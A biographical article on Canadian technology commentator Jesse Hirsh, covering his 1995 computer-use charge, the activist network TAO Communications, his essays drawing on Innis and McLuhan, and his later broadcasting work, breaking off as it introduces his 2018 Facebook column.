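# Jesse Hirsh: Canadian technology commentator, researcher and broadcaster

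## Who is Jesse Hirsh, and what did he do in Toronto's early internet movement?

Jesse Hirsh is a Canadian writer, broadcaster and public speaker who has commented on the internet, the media and power since the mid-1990s. He started as an anarchist organiser in Toronto, where he sent out a political newsletter over the internet and then helped build TAO Communications, a volunteer-run network that gave activists free email, mailing lists and web hosting. In a January 2010 interview for *This Magazine*, Rea McNamara introduced him as a former anarcho-syndicalist (an anarchist who wants workers' unions to replace employers and the state) who now worked as an internet strategist, researcher and broadcaster. He has produced technology columns for the public broadcasters CBC and TVO, and took a master's degree on algorithmic media, in which software selects, ranks or produces what people see.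 His company, Metaviews Media Management Ltd., publishes a newsletter and podcast called Metaviews, where he now writes about AI.

### The Anarchives and the 1995 computer case

Hirsh's newsletter, *The Anarchives*, led to a criminal charge in 1995. Times Higher Education's *Terminal anarchist subjected to strip-search* (1995), a news report of 3 November, describes a 20-year-old who published it through University of Toronto email accounts belonging to his stepbrother and a friend. The newsletter was openly anarchist and attacked big business and the mass media. It also carried bits of computer code that were harmless in the reporter's view but ominous to read, such as a program for wiping a user's traces from a Unix system. In September 1998, Spunk Library's *Title Index*, the catalogue of an online anarchist archive, listed fourteen numbered issues of the newsletter's second volume and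 a "best of" the first.

A second version of events, longer and openly on Hirsh's side, comes from a newspaper column called "The Loonie's Egg". Computer underground Digest (1995), an electronic newsletter, carried it in October 1995, and Cohen (1995), a computer-security specialist, quoted much of it on the cypherpunks mailing list to attack it. According to the column, Hirsh began using his stepbrother's account in October 1994 to read online discussion groups, then started posting *The Anarchives* to them with his home telephone number. In January 1995 somebody at the University of British Columbia complained and wanted the postings stopped. The professor who oversaw student internet access told Times Higher Education that a couple of universities had asked why taxpayers were paying for an anarchist newsletter. He approached the friend whose account Hirsh was using. The friend panicked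 and denied knowing Hirsh, and the professor concluded that a hacker had broken in.

Two months of surveillance followed. Times Higher Education reports that the police monitored the account and that investigators eventually found Hirsh's name on an issue. According to the column, the professor monitored the account himself, recording every keystroke, and brought in the police only on 8 March 1995. The column also says Hirsh had signed his work all along. Both sources report that police then arrested Hirsh, strip-searched him and charged him with unauthorised use of a computer, under a new and hardly used section of the Criminal Code with a maximum penalty of ten years in prison.

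The case mattered to lawyers because the charge rested on the theory that only the university could decide who used the accounts it issued. Both account holders had let Hirsh use theirs. If a court had accepted this theory, anyone who borrowed a relative's password could have been prosecuted. The lawyers Times Higher Education consulted thought the case was the first of its kind and feared that, with universities handing out thousands of accounts a year, hundreds of innocuous habits could become crimes.

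No court ever ruled on the point, because the prosecution dropped the charges on 7 September 1995, minutes before the hearing, according to the column. Hirsh agreed to pay the university CAN$400 for computer time. The university had first asked for $1,560, while Hirsh put the real cost at $60. Times Higher Education attributes the outcome to the friend's admission that Hirsh had permission, which seems odd if the charge treated the account holder's consent as irrelevant. The wording of the offence may explain why her admission mattered. The news report gives no section number, but its description fits section 342.1, which Timusk, in *Computer crime*, a Carleton University honours paper, quotes as covering anyone who obtains a computer service "fraudulently and without colour of right". Colour of right means an honest belief that one is entitled to something, and a person who borrows an account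 with the holder's permission could plausibly claim to have that belief.

Cohen took a harder line, arguing that sharing an account almost always broke university rules and so probably broke the law, that the investigators were right to gather evidence quietly, and that Hirsh had conceded the offence by paying. That last inference seems weak, because a defendant facing a possible prison term has good reason to settle for about a quarter of the original demand, guilty or not. Prosecutors later used the same section of the Code in a very different case. Genosko's *The Case of ‘Mafiaboy’ and the Rhetorical Limits of Hacktivism* records that it was one of two provisions under which they charged the Montreal teenager who intermittently crippled the websites of Amazon, CNN, Dell, eBay and Yahoo in February 2000.

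Some biographies say Hirsh was a University of Toronto student when he was arrested, but the evidence is thin. The Times Higher Education column never individually calls him a student, and his reliance on other people's computer accounts suggests he didn't have his own. However, the column mentions "all three students", which seems to include him, and Hirsh wrote in 2000 that he had been studying at a university about five years earlier, without naming it. He was probably a student, but it is unclear whether he attended the University of Toronto.

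### How TAO Communications worked

Hirsh told Times Higher Education that he had seen his newsletter as a matter of free speech, but found that people are only as free as those in charge let them be. TAO was an attempt to let activists run their own servers, so that they would not need anyone's permission to use them. The stated motive had more to do with commerce than with law. Milberry's (2009) doctoral thesis on activists who build their own technology, *Geeks and Global Justice*, links TAO's creation to alarm at the commercialisation of the internet. One long-time member recalled wanting to secure worker-run access before companies had divided the networks among themselves.

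Hirsh gave the fullest inside description of the system in *The Battle of the Three Letter Acronyms*, a talk in Amsterdam on 2 June 2000 (Hirsh, 2000). He said that TAO began with donated labour, hardware and bandwidth, and ran free software, which anyone may copy and change, chiefly the GNU/Linux operating system. Its main service was mailing lists, but it also offered email, websites, chat and databases. It worked with unions and anti-racist organisations, with Korean, Tamil and Latino groups, and with pirate radio stations, which had been among its first interests.

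Hirsh insisted that TAO was not an internet service provider, because it did not sell access. He cited article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information through any media, and went further, arguing that communications facilities themselves should always be free. He regarded computer networks as a part of human thinking that sits outside the head, so that charging for access was like charging people to use their own minds. Paying for the labour behind the network was, he said, a different matter. That distinction is valid, but it did not settle how to fund the network, and Hirsh admitted that requests for help flooded in while resources stayed scarce. Resist!, a later Vancouver group that grew out of TAO's branch there, charged for email on a sliding scale starting at $2 a month, though according to Milberry most of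 its members paid nothing.

TAO asked its members for solidarity instead of money. Each new member took on rights and responsibilities towards the whole organisation under a statement of unity. TAO had adapted the statement from the ten-point programme of the Black Panther Party, the American Black revolutionary organisation, making it international and anti-authoritarian. People joined through an existing member, and Hirsh maintained that only a face-to-face meeting could teach an outsider what the organisation was. This kept the network political, but presumably also excluded some people who had a good cause and knew no members.

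*On cyber syndicalism* (Shantz, 2016) reports that TAO grew from one machine to at least eight, serving more than 1,000 members, both individuals and organisations, who ran thousands of lists and hundreds of web pages. In 1999 its workers joined the Industrial Workers of the World, a revolutionary union, hoping to form a branch among Toronto's telecommunications workers. Milberry also reports workspaces in Toronto and Vancouver and fledgling groups in six other cities, including Montreal, Boston and New York. In Vancouver, members ran a computer lab for activists and residents of the Downtown Eastside.

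TAO's most durable project was probably A-Infos, a multilingual news service by and for anarchists. McNamara credits Hirsh with founding it, but the dates make that hard to accept. Milberry says it began in 1990 as an offline network linking anarchist movements in different countries, and that TAO helped it move onto the internet in 1995 and hosted its Canadian site. Shantz's account begins with the online version, a mailing list that combined postal addresses gathered by *The Anarchives* with an existing European email list. Freedom Press, an anarchist publisher in London, backed it. In Amsterdam, Hirsh claimed only that TAO had been "instrumental" in establishing the service. According to Shantz, A-Infos eventually reached over 1,200 subscribers in at least twelve languages.

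### Names, dates and credit

The name TAO has several explanations. Milberry derives it from The Anarchives Online, the project's original form in 1994. The University of Victoria, which holds a TAO pamphlet, expands it as The Anarchy Organization. Shantz treats that expansion as one of several jokes, along with The Apples and Oranges, and Hirsh spoke in Amsterdam of Taoist politics. Sources also disagree about OAT, the reversed acronym. The university's catalogue expands it as Organizing for Autonomous Telecomms and lists TAO as a project of OAT. Milberry says it stood for "Organize. Autonomize. Triumph." and was the smaller group that TAO eventually became.

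The starting date is a more serious problem because Hirsh contributed to the confusion. In 2000 he wrote a chapter, "The Media Cluster", for a collection on communications policy from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives. A note to the chapter calls TAO "a direct derivative" of the Media Collective, a Toronto group that by his own account began in 1997. But according to the biographical note at the front of the book, he had been helping to build the tao.ca networks for five years, since about 1995. The Amsterdam talk also mentions five years of organising, and the earlier date fits Milberry's history. Perhaps the Media Collective's people and ideas reshaped an existing network, but Hirsh doesn't say so in the chapter.

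Milberry calls Hirsh a co-founder of TAO, and it seems safe to credit him with the online form of *The Anarchives* and much of the group's public argument. The machines, the software and the branches in other cities were collective work. Shantz's account of TAO doesn't mention Hirsh. *The Anarchives* may not have been entirely his creation either, since Shantz says the Toronto publication had been collecting addresses since the 1960s, before Hirsh was born.

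These histories are only partly independent of Hirsh. Milberry corresponded with him in 2009, when he told her that the founders had cared more about political intelligence and philosophy than about technology. One passage in Shantz closely follows Hirsh's Amsterdam talk, including the complaint about the "fetishization" of the new and the decision to embrace something old, though Shantz replaces Hirsh's Taoism with revolutionary unionism. Either Shantz drew on the talk or both used phrases common in TAO. If the phrases were common, some of what reads as Hirsh's personal style belonged to the group.

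TAO's influence on later activism is also uncertain. Milberry considers its federation of self-governing local groups the basis for Indymedia, the network of activist news sites that began with the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle. That influence may have come through the Direct Action Media Network, a forerunner of Indymedia that TAO had supported, according to Shantz. Hirsh also had readers abroad. Neil Birrell praised his "delicious parody" of a conference in Canada in the introduction to an issue of the anarchist journal *The Raven* about the internet.

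### "The Battle of the Three Letter Acronyms"

The Amsterdam audience had come to a conference criticising the "new economy", the belief that the internet had changed the rules of business. Hirsh spent much of his time criticising his own side. The acronyms in his title included the WTO and the IMF, along with three of their opponents, DAN (the Direct Action Network), PGA (Peoples' Global Action) and IMC (the Independent Media Centers of Indymedia). He argued that both camps organised by email, shared a faith in the internet, and put their effort into spin and tactics while neglecting long-term strategy. In his view, each was trying to contain the other inside its own story, and the street battles in Seattle and Washington had turned into a sort of carnival.

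Hirsh's example was an occupation in Toronto in late January 1998. Near the end of a one-day student strike, anarchists and socialists walked into the foyer of the headquarters of one of Canada's largest banks and stayed the night. The bank let them stay and paid $40 an hour for each police officer who remained to watch them. The next day the bank announced that it supported the students against the government, and the government announced that it supported them against the banks. The protesters had supposed they were occupying the centre of Canadian capital. Hirsh reasoned that because money now moved electronically, occupying the building gave them no control over the money, and the institutions could talk their way out of danger.

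The story illustrates the argument well but is weaker as proof. The bank may simply have decided that a peaceful night would harm it less than pictures of police dragging students across the floor. Companies made that kind of calculation long before electronic money. Hirsh also does not show that such an occupation would have worked in the past.

Hirsh was blunter about the movement's membership. He said people of colour suffered most from global capitalism, yet most members of groups like DAN were well-educated, middle-class and white, and he wondered aloud whether this was a new kind of noblesse oblige. He asked how such groups chose their targets and whom they consulted, then asked the same about the IMF and the World Bank. He also thought activists were overwhelmed by their own messages and needed selection and context. In his view, corporate media edited with great care, while alternative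 media treated the absence of editing as freedom and produced noise.

Hirsh contrasted all this with the material side of the network, where the telecommunications companies that owned the infrastructure were merging rapidly. "The Internet does not exist", he told the conference, meaning that the word hid the cables, companies and people that made communication possible. TAO's task was to turn online contact into real political and social ties. Hirsh examined TAO less critically than its allies. TAO was a three-letter acronym too, and it did most of its work through mailing lists, but he did not say who its members were or how it would spare them the noise he complained about.

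### Hackers after Y2K

Five months earlier, Hirsh had made a related argument in *Thoughts on Hacktivism Post-Y2K*, an eight-page pamphlet on hacktivism, or hacking for political ends. The University of Victoria's catalogue dates it to 5 January 2000, days after the date change that many people had feared would crash the world's computers. According to the university's summary, Hirsh saw the Y2K scare as a sign that most people did not understand the networks they depended on and viewed them with a confused, almost mystical awe. He argued that corporations encouraged this on purpose, since customers who know the internet only as a finished product will not think of it as a social tool they might control.

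Hackers disturbed the arrangement because a successful attack weakened public trust in a company's ability to protect its data and made people curious about what went on inside the machine. Hackers therefore helped the public see the internet as a place where companies and governments exercised control, and where people might resist it. The effect on curiosity is doubtful. A frightened customer may well want a bigger company and stronger security, and when the professor believed in 1995 that he had a hacker in his system, he collected evidence for the police.

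### The Media Collective and communal intellectual property

Hirsh's chapter "The Media Cluster" covers the failure of the Media Collective, a group of artists and activists who practised culture jamming, the subversion of advertising and mass media for political purposes. Hirsh traced the group's methods to hip hop and computer hacking, two cultures that advanced by reworking existing material, often in defiance of intellectual property law. Members made small magazines and websites from whatever was at hand and shared them.

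The collective broke down as more people took up the idea, losing its coherence and its capacity for democratic control. Hirsh wrote that its members had been so keen to share and appropriate that they neglected to build any structure to defend themselves. Although they could stop believing in intellectual property, the rest of society still believed in it, and they could not keep what they had won.

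The chapter's larger argument starts from the point that ideas can be copied without limit, so intellectual property has value only because law and custom create scarcity by restricting the copying. Free software seemed to offer an alternative. If the code cost nothing, people would pay for installing, adapting and maintaining it, and that money could stay in the community where the work was done. Hirsh doubted this would happen on its own. Investors were already putting large sums into Linux companies, and he thought whoever owned the property would still set the rules, however radical the young programmers were. He connected the pattern to Innis's "monopoly of knowledge", the control over knowledge, and so over power, that a dominant medium gives to those who command it.

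His remedy was to copy the media conglomerates, which grew by merging and pooling their holdings so that each product supported the next. Communities and social networks could likewise hold ideas, tools and creative work in common and run their own facilities outside the market, an arrangement Hirsh called communalised intellectual property. His model for organising it was the "media cluster", which many groups could adopt without joining a single body. Tools developed in these facilities could then go back into the market and make it less unequal.

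The proposal addresses only part of the failure that prompted it. Shared facilities would have given the Media Collective something to defend. But Hirsh named no licence, contract or form of ownership that would stop a company from taking the shared resources. He also gave no procedure for settling disputes once the membership grew beyond a circle of friends, which was how the collective had lost control. The free software movement had already dealt with the first problem through copyleft, a type of licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified program to pass on the same freedoms. The chapter also claims that artificial scarcity exists "only because we allow it to", which is hard to reconcile with the collapse of a group that had refused to allow it.

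By then Hirsh had two ventures under way. WuWei Productions was a plan to bring the internet to television. His biographical note describes the other, OpenFlows, as a public interest research organisation offering facilities for "open source intelligence", or knowledge that people gather and develop in the open, much as programmers develop free software.

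## What did he take from Innis and McLuhan, and what did he study as a graduate student?

Hirsh drew much of his view that whoever owns a network sets its rules from two scholars who taught at the University of Toronto. Harold Innis (1894–1952) was an economic historian who turned late in life to the history of communication. Marshall McLuhan (1911–1980) was a professor of English who built on Innis's work and became famous in the 1960s for arguing that a medium changes people more than its content does. In his chapter for the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, Hirsh recalled studying Innis at university in about 1995, just as the web was reaching the public, and seeing Innis's "story of empire" play out again. It is less clear how Hirsh came to McLuhan.

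### Was Hirsh at the McLuhan Program?

People usually trace McLuhan's influence on Hirsh to the McLuhan Program in Culture and Technology. The University of Toronto started it for McLuhan in 1963 as the Centre for Culture and Technology, which at first was little more than a card pinned to his office door. It joined the university's Faculty of Information in 1994. Derrick de Kerckhove, McLuhan's former student and translator, directed it from 1983 to 2008, which includes all of Hirsh's years with TAO.

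An undated speaker profile from Convenience Retailing describes Hirsh as "educated at" the Program. The profile is promotional copy, presumably supplied by Hirsh or an agent, and gives no dates, course or qualification. The biographical note to his 2000 chapter lists TAO, OpenFlows and the number of his union local, but mentions neither a degree nor the Program. The biography on his website also omits the Program. These omissions are weak evidence against the claim, since an anarchist organiser had little reason to advertise a university connection in 2000.

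"Educated at" could also mean several things. In *The Centre on the Margins*, Sharma, writing as director of the Centre for Culture and Technology, describes the Monday Night Seminars, where McLuhan hosted students, members of the public and the occasional celebrity. Later directors kept them going on and off, and the centre has continued the tradition with free seminars. A person could therefore have learned a lot there without enrolling. Hirsh may well have had some contact with the Program, but no record from it or dated statement by him seems to settle whether he was a student, a researcher or a regular visitor.

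His writing resembles the Program's. Its staff liked to analyse current events with McLuhan's "laws of media", four effects that McLuhan thought every medium had. A medium enhances some human ability, makes something older obsolete, retrieves something lost, and reverses into its opposite when pushed to an extreme. *Dean's Hot* (2004), a post on the Program's blog What is The Message?, argues that Howard Dean's internet campaign for the American presidency "retrieved" the 1960 election, when Kennedy used television to win over a decisive group of voters. Another post that week describes copyright as having reversed from encouraging creative work into stifling it.

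Hirsh was using the same four verbs by 1998, but he could have learned them from library books. In *McLuhan's Pedagogical Art*, Marchessault dates renewed interest in McLuhan to the mid-1990s and connects it with internet culture. *Wired*, the magazine that did most to celebrate that culture, had adopted McLuhan as its patron saint.

### The ideas he borrowed

Innis became known for the staples thesis, the theory that exports of raw materials such as fur, cod and timber shaped Canada's economy and institutions. He later studied communication in much the same way, asking how societies were affected by depending on a particular material for their records, and who controlled the use of that material.

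Stone, clay and parchment last a long time. Innis called these media biased towards time because he thought they favoured religion, tradition and continuity. Papyrus and paper are light and easy to transport, so a government can use them to send orders over long distances. He called them biased towards space and associated them with administration, trade and conquest. A society that relies too heavily on one kind will be good at either lasting or expanding, and bad at the other.

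A monopoly of knowledge arises because media take skill or money to use. Medieval monks could copy books on parchment and read Latin, so they had great influence over what everyone else could know. Outsiders then have a reason to look for another medium, and paper and printing eventually ended the monks' monopoly. Innis thought that a second medium could correct the bias of the first, and that large empires depended on such a balance. In the Byzantine Empire, by his account, papyrus served the imperial bureaucracy while parchment served the church.

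McLuhan's rear-view mirror is the idea that people understand a new technology through the one it replaces, as they did when they called the car a horseless carriage, and so enter the future looking backwards. The global village was his name for a world in which electronic media involve everybody in everybody else's affairs. He did not expect it to be peaceful, since villagers know one another's business and quarrel about it.

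### "Hacking Reality"

Hirsh (1998) combined all of this in *Hacking Reality*, an essay subtitled "Why the Internet does not exist". He posted it on 4 October 1998 to nettime, a mailing list for criticism of internet culture. It begins with a joke in which Buddha, Lao Tzu and Confucius walk into a bar. Buddha asks what you would call a world of multiple paradox, Lao Tzu answers "A paradise," and Confucius offers to buy it. For the rest of the essay, Confucius stands for "global capitalist man", a figure who has little to do with the philosopher.

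The joke introduces the claim in the subtitle. Hirsh thought that what people experience online is shared thought, which has no location and which nobody can own. In his view, the word "Internet" turns it into a thing that can have a price. He rewrote the opening of the Tao Te Ching as "The Internet that is the Internet is not the Internet." He also called the internet a red herring, because people were debating how to make it democratic while democracy declined everywhere else.

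Hirsh next uses the rear-view mirror. In his account, Confucius decides where society should go by looking at a past he has interpreted to suit himself, then presents the result as the only possible future. Hacking reality starts with recognising that this view is a mirror. The passage uses all four of McLuhan's verbs. Seeing the mirror enhances people's view of the present, makes Confucius's plans obsolete and retrieves people's ability to decide for themselves, and the whole operation reverses the mirror. McLuhan's four laws describe what a medium does to people, mostly without their noticing, but Hirsh turns them into things people could set out to do.

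Hirsh then drew on Innis to argue that an electronic monopoly of knowledge was replacing the one based on print. He cited corporate mergers, trade agreements, the deregulation of telecommunications and the concentration of media ownership as signs of this. In Innis's scheme, an empire needs one system to administer space and another to sustain it over time. Hirsh called the first "artificial intelligence" and the second "virtual reality".

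He used "artificial intelligence" to mean a way of organising society through networks. The term covered the global market, communications systems and the general habit of letting networks manage how people deal with the world. He drew on McLuhan's view that print encourages people to externalise their experience while electronic media encourage them to internalise it. He saw AI as the hybrid that managed the exchange between print and electronic media, such as between newspaper and television or book and internet.

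Hirsh equated virtual reality with consumerism, which he compared to a religion with many gods. Believers choose their own gods and can become them by buying the right products. He thought this made people feel powerful while cutting them off from any responsibility to others. He wrote that advertisers bought the audience as a product under broadcasting, but that under virtual reality "the audience becomes the prisoner", watched all the time and paying for the experience.

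Hirsh considered the market the most powerful form of AI because governments were handing it their authority. Public debt and global information technology had made governments dependent on transnational corporations, which preferred to settle political questions in the market because their power came from it. Deregulation then made this transfer of authority hard to undo. Hirsh wrote that many analysts regarded these changes as an act of faith, and he thought faith had become a form of policy. He described AI as accumulating the wealth and virtual reality as keeping up the appearance of free trade.

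The essay ends with ten demands, including a guaranteed income for those without work, decent housing, the gradual abolition of prisons and free access to all media. They closely follow the Black Panther programme that TAO had adapted, and are probably TAO's own statement. Hirsh replaces the Panthers' first demand, for the power to determine the destiny of the Black community, with a demand for "the power to resist tyranny and inevitability".

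### Does the argument hold together?

It would be a mistake to read the essay as an early forecast about intelligent machines. Hirsh discussed no computer program and called AI a "dominant metaphor" in the management of society. When he tried to say what the market was, he suggested a neural network of expert systems "comprised entirely of humans", namely the ruling class. (A neural network is software loosely modelled on brain cells, and an expert system is a program that applies a specialist's rules.)

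The metaphor has some merit. Markets combine scattered information into results that nobody in particular chose, and politicians sometimes treat those results as verdicts. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar comparison in 1945, likening the price system to a machine for registering change, though he meant it as praise.

But Hirsh also believed the free market was a fiction. He wrote that a few global giants were running "a capitalist command economy". If a few companies give the orders, then the market isn't a self-organising intelligence, and calling it one makes those companies harder to see. His own example supports this objection. Days before he posted the essay, a group of large banks had rescued Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund close to collapse. Hirsh cited the rescue as a case of the rich looking after themselves, which seems fair, but it was a deal that identifiable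 people made in a matter of days. He did not mention that the fund had relied heavily on mathematical models for its trading, although this was about the closest anything in the essay came to machines steering a market.

Hirsh's use of Innis has a different weakness, which is that it is hard to see how virtual reality could give an empire continuity. Innis's time-biased media preserve things, and the religions that relied on them lasted for centuries. Hirsh's virtual reality lets people change identity faster than their bodies or brains could manage, and he described the new empire as living in an "accelerated present". Innis worried that the modern West had lost its sense of time, and consumerism as Hirsh described it looks like a symptom of that problem. AI and virtual reality are also not separate media that could check each other, as papyrus and parchment were, because both run on the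 same networks and, by Hirsh's account, serve the same owners.

Hirsh also used his labels rather loosely. In the 1998 essay he describes the market as artificial intelligence, but in the first paragraph of his 2000 chapter it is "a virtual reality commonly called the global market". If the same institution can be either the administration or the religion, the distinction probably isn't very useful.

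A deeper tension is over whether people or technology cause social change. Late in the essay, Hirsh insisted that humans were driving the change, not technology. People had designed and used the systems, so the important question was which people were in control. Yet much of the essay before that treats media as the cause. He argued that electronic communication revives the habits of oral culture and weakens the emphasis on the self, which undermines the elite. Near the end, he wrote that once society is saturated with media, attention "reverses" from the networks back to human beings. If saturation alone produces that reversal, it isn't clear why the ten demands and a movement are needed.

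Innis's account partly reconciles Hirsh's two claims. In that account, people hold monopolies of knowledge. The medium makes some kinds of power easier to acquire, but somebody still has to acquire it, and others can resist. On this reading, Hirsh's attack on "technological determinism" is aimed at rulers who present their own decisions as inevitable progress. McLuhan's view is harder to reconcile with Hirsh's claims, because he thought a medium had its main effects whatever its users intended. Hirsh seems to have wanted Innis's politics and McLuhan's style, and he didn't say where the two conflicted.

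By 2000 Hirsh was drawing more on Innis than on McLuhan. His chapter adapts McLuhan's best-known slogan, "the medium is the message", to say that the real message of the internet was "the politics of monopoly". He argued that whenever culture pushes towards decentralisation, politics and economics pull back towards the centre. The internet let anyone publish, but large companies gained most from it because of their scale, and he joked that one might as well call it America Online, after the biggest access company of the time. This version is easier to test than the one about Confucius, because one can count mergers and measure market shares.

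Hirsh drew on McLuhan mainly in his plans for television. McLuhan had taught that the content of a new medium is an older one, as films took their stories from novels. Hirsh's television venture, WuWei Productions, proposed the opposite in a show called *TV Eats the Internet*. Television would absorb the internet because it already reached the audience that online companies were still hoping to attract.

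### The master's degree in algorithmic media

Hirsh returned to university years later for a master's degree at Ryerson University in Toronto, which became Toronto Metropolitan University in 2022. His own website and *Hirsh Jesse, Futurist*, a staff page from McMaster University in Ontario, both give the subject as algorithmic media. The two biographies share several phrases, so Hirsh probably wrote both. But McMaster hired him on contract to teach graduate students in its public policy programme and had reason to check his qualifications, so the degree itself is much better supported than his education at the McLuhan Program.

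Convenience Retailing describes his graduate degree as focusing on algorithms and "predictive analytics", the use of past data to estimate what people will do next. That is compatible with algorithmic media, because a service that recommends videos or news has to predict what each person will watch or read. None of these profiles gives a year, a thesis title or a supervisor. Hirsh isn't on York University's list of master's papers from a communication programme it ran jointly with Ryerson, but the list may cover only students registered at York, or he may have taken a different programme. No thesis or research paper by him appears to be publicly available, so his research question, method and findings are unknown.

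In *Jesse Hirsh*, an undated episode of the podcast Turtles All the Way, Hirsh discussed how software assembles each person's media from their past behaviour, likes and dislikes. According to the programme's summary, he considered whether algorithms determine people's experience of culture or are determined by it, and whether this might produce a culture detached from reality. The conversation kept returning to where power lies and who or what creates the systems people live by.

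That is close to his 1998 question about which humans were in control, but it covers "what" as well as "who". It also suits a reader of Innis, because the company that runs a ranking system can see how it works and what everyone is doing on it, while each user sees only their own results. That looks like a monopoly of knowledge in a fairly exact sense. It is impossible to say whether Hirsh made that argument in his degree.

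The two-way question improves on "Hacking Reality", where influence mostly runs in one direction at a time. If a service learns from what people click, and people click on what it shows them, neither taste nor software comes first. Small preferences can then reinforce themselves, which makes a culture "detached from reality" possible. This also makes the claim difficult to prove, because a researcher would need to know what people would have chosen without the ranking. The summary includes no data on this, so the podcast is evidence of Hirsh's interests rather than of any findings.

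Hirsh was just as wary of governments that promised to restrain the technology companies. On The Big Story, a Canadian news podcast, he discussed a federal bill meant to make digital companies support Canadian culture, as broadcasters and cable companies already did. Asked how the government would describe the bill's purpose, he said the government's "biggest spin" was that it was battling the tech giants and making them give something back through taxes and cultural funding.

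### Cognitive computing at IBM

According to a short author note at ITBusiness.ca, a Canadian technology news site, Hirsh had recently completed his master's and was at the "IBM Canada Innovation Space, researching and writing about cognitive computing". The note describes his interests as the intersection of technology and politics, particularly democracy and artificial intelligence, by which he then meant actual software.

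Cognitive computing was IBM's term for systems such as Watson, the program that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson took a question in ordinary language, searched a large body of text for possible answers and ranked them by how likely each was to be right. IBM then sold the technology to businesses and encouraged universities to find uses for it. According to a document from York Region, the municipality north of Toronto, ten universities competed to create a business based on Watson. The University of Toronto came second with a legal application that searched twenty years of family case history.

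The note has no date. According to the York Region document, Ontario's premier announced an initiative on 24 February 2016, alongside the heads of IBM Canada and Ryerson, to help up to 500 small and medium-sized companies. The province was contributing up to $22.75 million, and IBM another $24.75 million in cognitive and cloud technologies and expertise. A stay at about that time would make sense, because Hirsh had just left Ryerson and IBM was promoting the technology he was writing about. But nothing connects him to the initiative, and the date remains a guess.

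ITBusiness.ca also doesn't report whether IBM paid him, invited him or just gave him a desk, which would affect how much weight to give anything he wrote there about the company's products. In 1998 he had warned that corporations were building a new monopoly of knowledge, and a writer who depends on such a corporation for access to its technology is in an awkward position to judge it. But he had also complained in 2000 that people were giving up their understanding of computer systems in return for ease of use, and spending time inside IBM was one way to learn how such a system worked.

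## What did he do as a technology columnist and broadcaster?

Over the two decades after 2000, Hirsh explained the internet on other people's programmes. He probably never made *TV Eats the Internet*, the show he described that year in his chapter for the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives. His later biographies list plenty of television work but mention neither the show nor WuWei Productions.

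### Where he worked, and when

The best evidence is about Hirsh's work for CBC, Canada's national public broadcaster. A speaker note for a 2014 symposium of Ontario planners says he had a weekly, nationally syndicated column on CBC Radio. A syndicated columnist usually gives much the same short interview to several local hosts in turn. How many stations carried Hirsh's column is unknown. By November 2018 he was the technology columnist on *Metro Morning*, CBC Radio's breakfast programme in Toronto.

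Less is documented about his television work. Hirsh reportedly had a weekly spot on CBC Newsworld, the CBC's cable news channel, presumably before it became CBC News Network in 2009. He also reportedly co-hosted *3D: Dialogue*, an interfaith programme on the multicultural broadcaster Omni Television, in about 2006. National Speakers Bureau, the agency that sells his talks, lists Omni, TVO, Global, Citytv, MuchMusic and the Toronto radio stations CFRB and Jazz FM as past employers, but gives no dates.

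The *Media* page of Hirsh's website lists one appearance on TVO, Ontario's public educational broadcaster, in a 2020 documentary called *Margin of Error: AI, Polling and Elections*. This seems to be his only dated work on AI for either public broadcaster, and the page doesn't include what he argued in it.

Jesse Brown, not Hirsh, hosted the technology programme *Search Engine*, first at CBC and then at TVO. People could easily confuse the two because they share a first name and both covered technology for these broadcasters. In *search engine radio*, the law professor Michael Geist described Brown's CBC pilot as "collaborative public radio" to which listeners could suggest material.

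It is also unclear when Hirsh started. *An Issue Worth Torching Your Job Over* (2018), an episode of Canadaland, the media-criticism podcast that Brown later founded, credits him with 25 years at CBC. That would put his start in 1993, when he was about 18 and had not yet taken *The Anarchives* online. The biographical note to his 2000 chapter calls him a writer and public speaker and doesn't mention broadcasting. The figure may be a mistake, or it may include interviews he gave to CBC programmes.

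### Facebook as a place to organise

Hirsh's view of Facebook changed a good deal during these years. At the end of 2009, Prime Minister Stephen Harper had Parliament prorogued, or suspended, until March. Opponents formed a Facebook group, and by the time McNamara interviewed Hirsh for *This Magazine* on 8 January 2010, it had more members than Sault Ste. Marie had residents. Some commentators dismissed the group, saying that joining took no effort and meant nothing.

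Hirsh had just published a blog post, "Canadian Democracy in Crisis", addressed to the "creative class", the urban theorist Richard Florida's term for people who earn their living from ideas. According to McNamara, Hirsh wanted them to work together and use a "diversity of tactics" so that the older media could not compartmentalise the story. Protesters against the World Trade Organization had used that phrase to mean that groups with different methods would not condemn one another. Hirsh was now asking professionals to help with spin, though in Amsterdam ten years earlier he had scolded activists for caring too much about it.

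The scoffers were partly wrong. The group passed 200,000 members, and on 23 January people rallied in dozens of cities. But Parliament stayed closed until March, as Harper had planned, and his party won a majority the following year. Hirsh's advice covered how to keep a story alive, which the protesters did for several weeks, but not how attention would make a prime minister change his mind.

### The Academy of the Impossible

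In 2011 Hirsh and the author Emily Pohl-Weary founded the Academy of the Impossible, a school in Toronto where students were also supposed to teach. Streets of Toronto's *What goes on at The Academy of the Impossible?*, written about a month after the school opened, describes courses in public speaking, self-defence, running a political campaign, posting videos to YouTube and legal hacking. Hirsh said the school's mandate was empowerment, and he wanted students of any age, provided they took an active part.

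Streets of Toronto presents the Academy as a merger of Hirsh's technical knowledge and Pohl-Weary's work with young writers. Wong, in the arts magazine *Broken Pencil*, traces it to Pohl-Weary alone. She started a writing workshop in 2008 in the basement of a library in the Parkdale neighbourhood, and the Academy grew out of the group that formed there. Many of the group's writers later took part in the Academy's programmes. By Wong's account, Hirsh joined an established group with its own way of working, which is a reason not to call the Academy his invention.

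Like TAO, the Academy had to find a way to pay for what it offered free. Grants from arts agencies and other sources covered Pohl-Weary's group. Hirsh's sessions were free to members, while outsiders usually paid at the door, according to Streets of Toronto. Wong describes the courses as pay-what-you-can, so the terms may have varied or changed. The Academy gave up its premises on Wallace Avenue after about two years and met in various places from December 2013. The rent may have been the reason, since the founders had worried about overheads from the beginning.

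It is hard to tell how well the teaching worked. Wong thought the school judged itself by inspiration and community, and neither article reports how many students there were or what they did afterwards. Hirsh also used the idea in one of his keynotes offered by National Speakers Bureau, "The Future of Education is Each One Teach One", in which he argues that learning should be peer to peer and on demand.

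### The Facebook column of November 2018

Hirsh's best-known broadcast is his *Metro Morning* column of 19 November 2018. Days earlier, the *New York Times* had reported that Facebook's leaders knew about Russian interference on the site and tried to conceal it. The news magazine *Maclean's* printed the full transcript of the column in *Read the interview about Facebook the CBC refuses to publish*.

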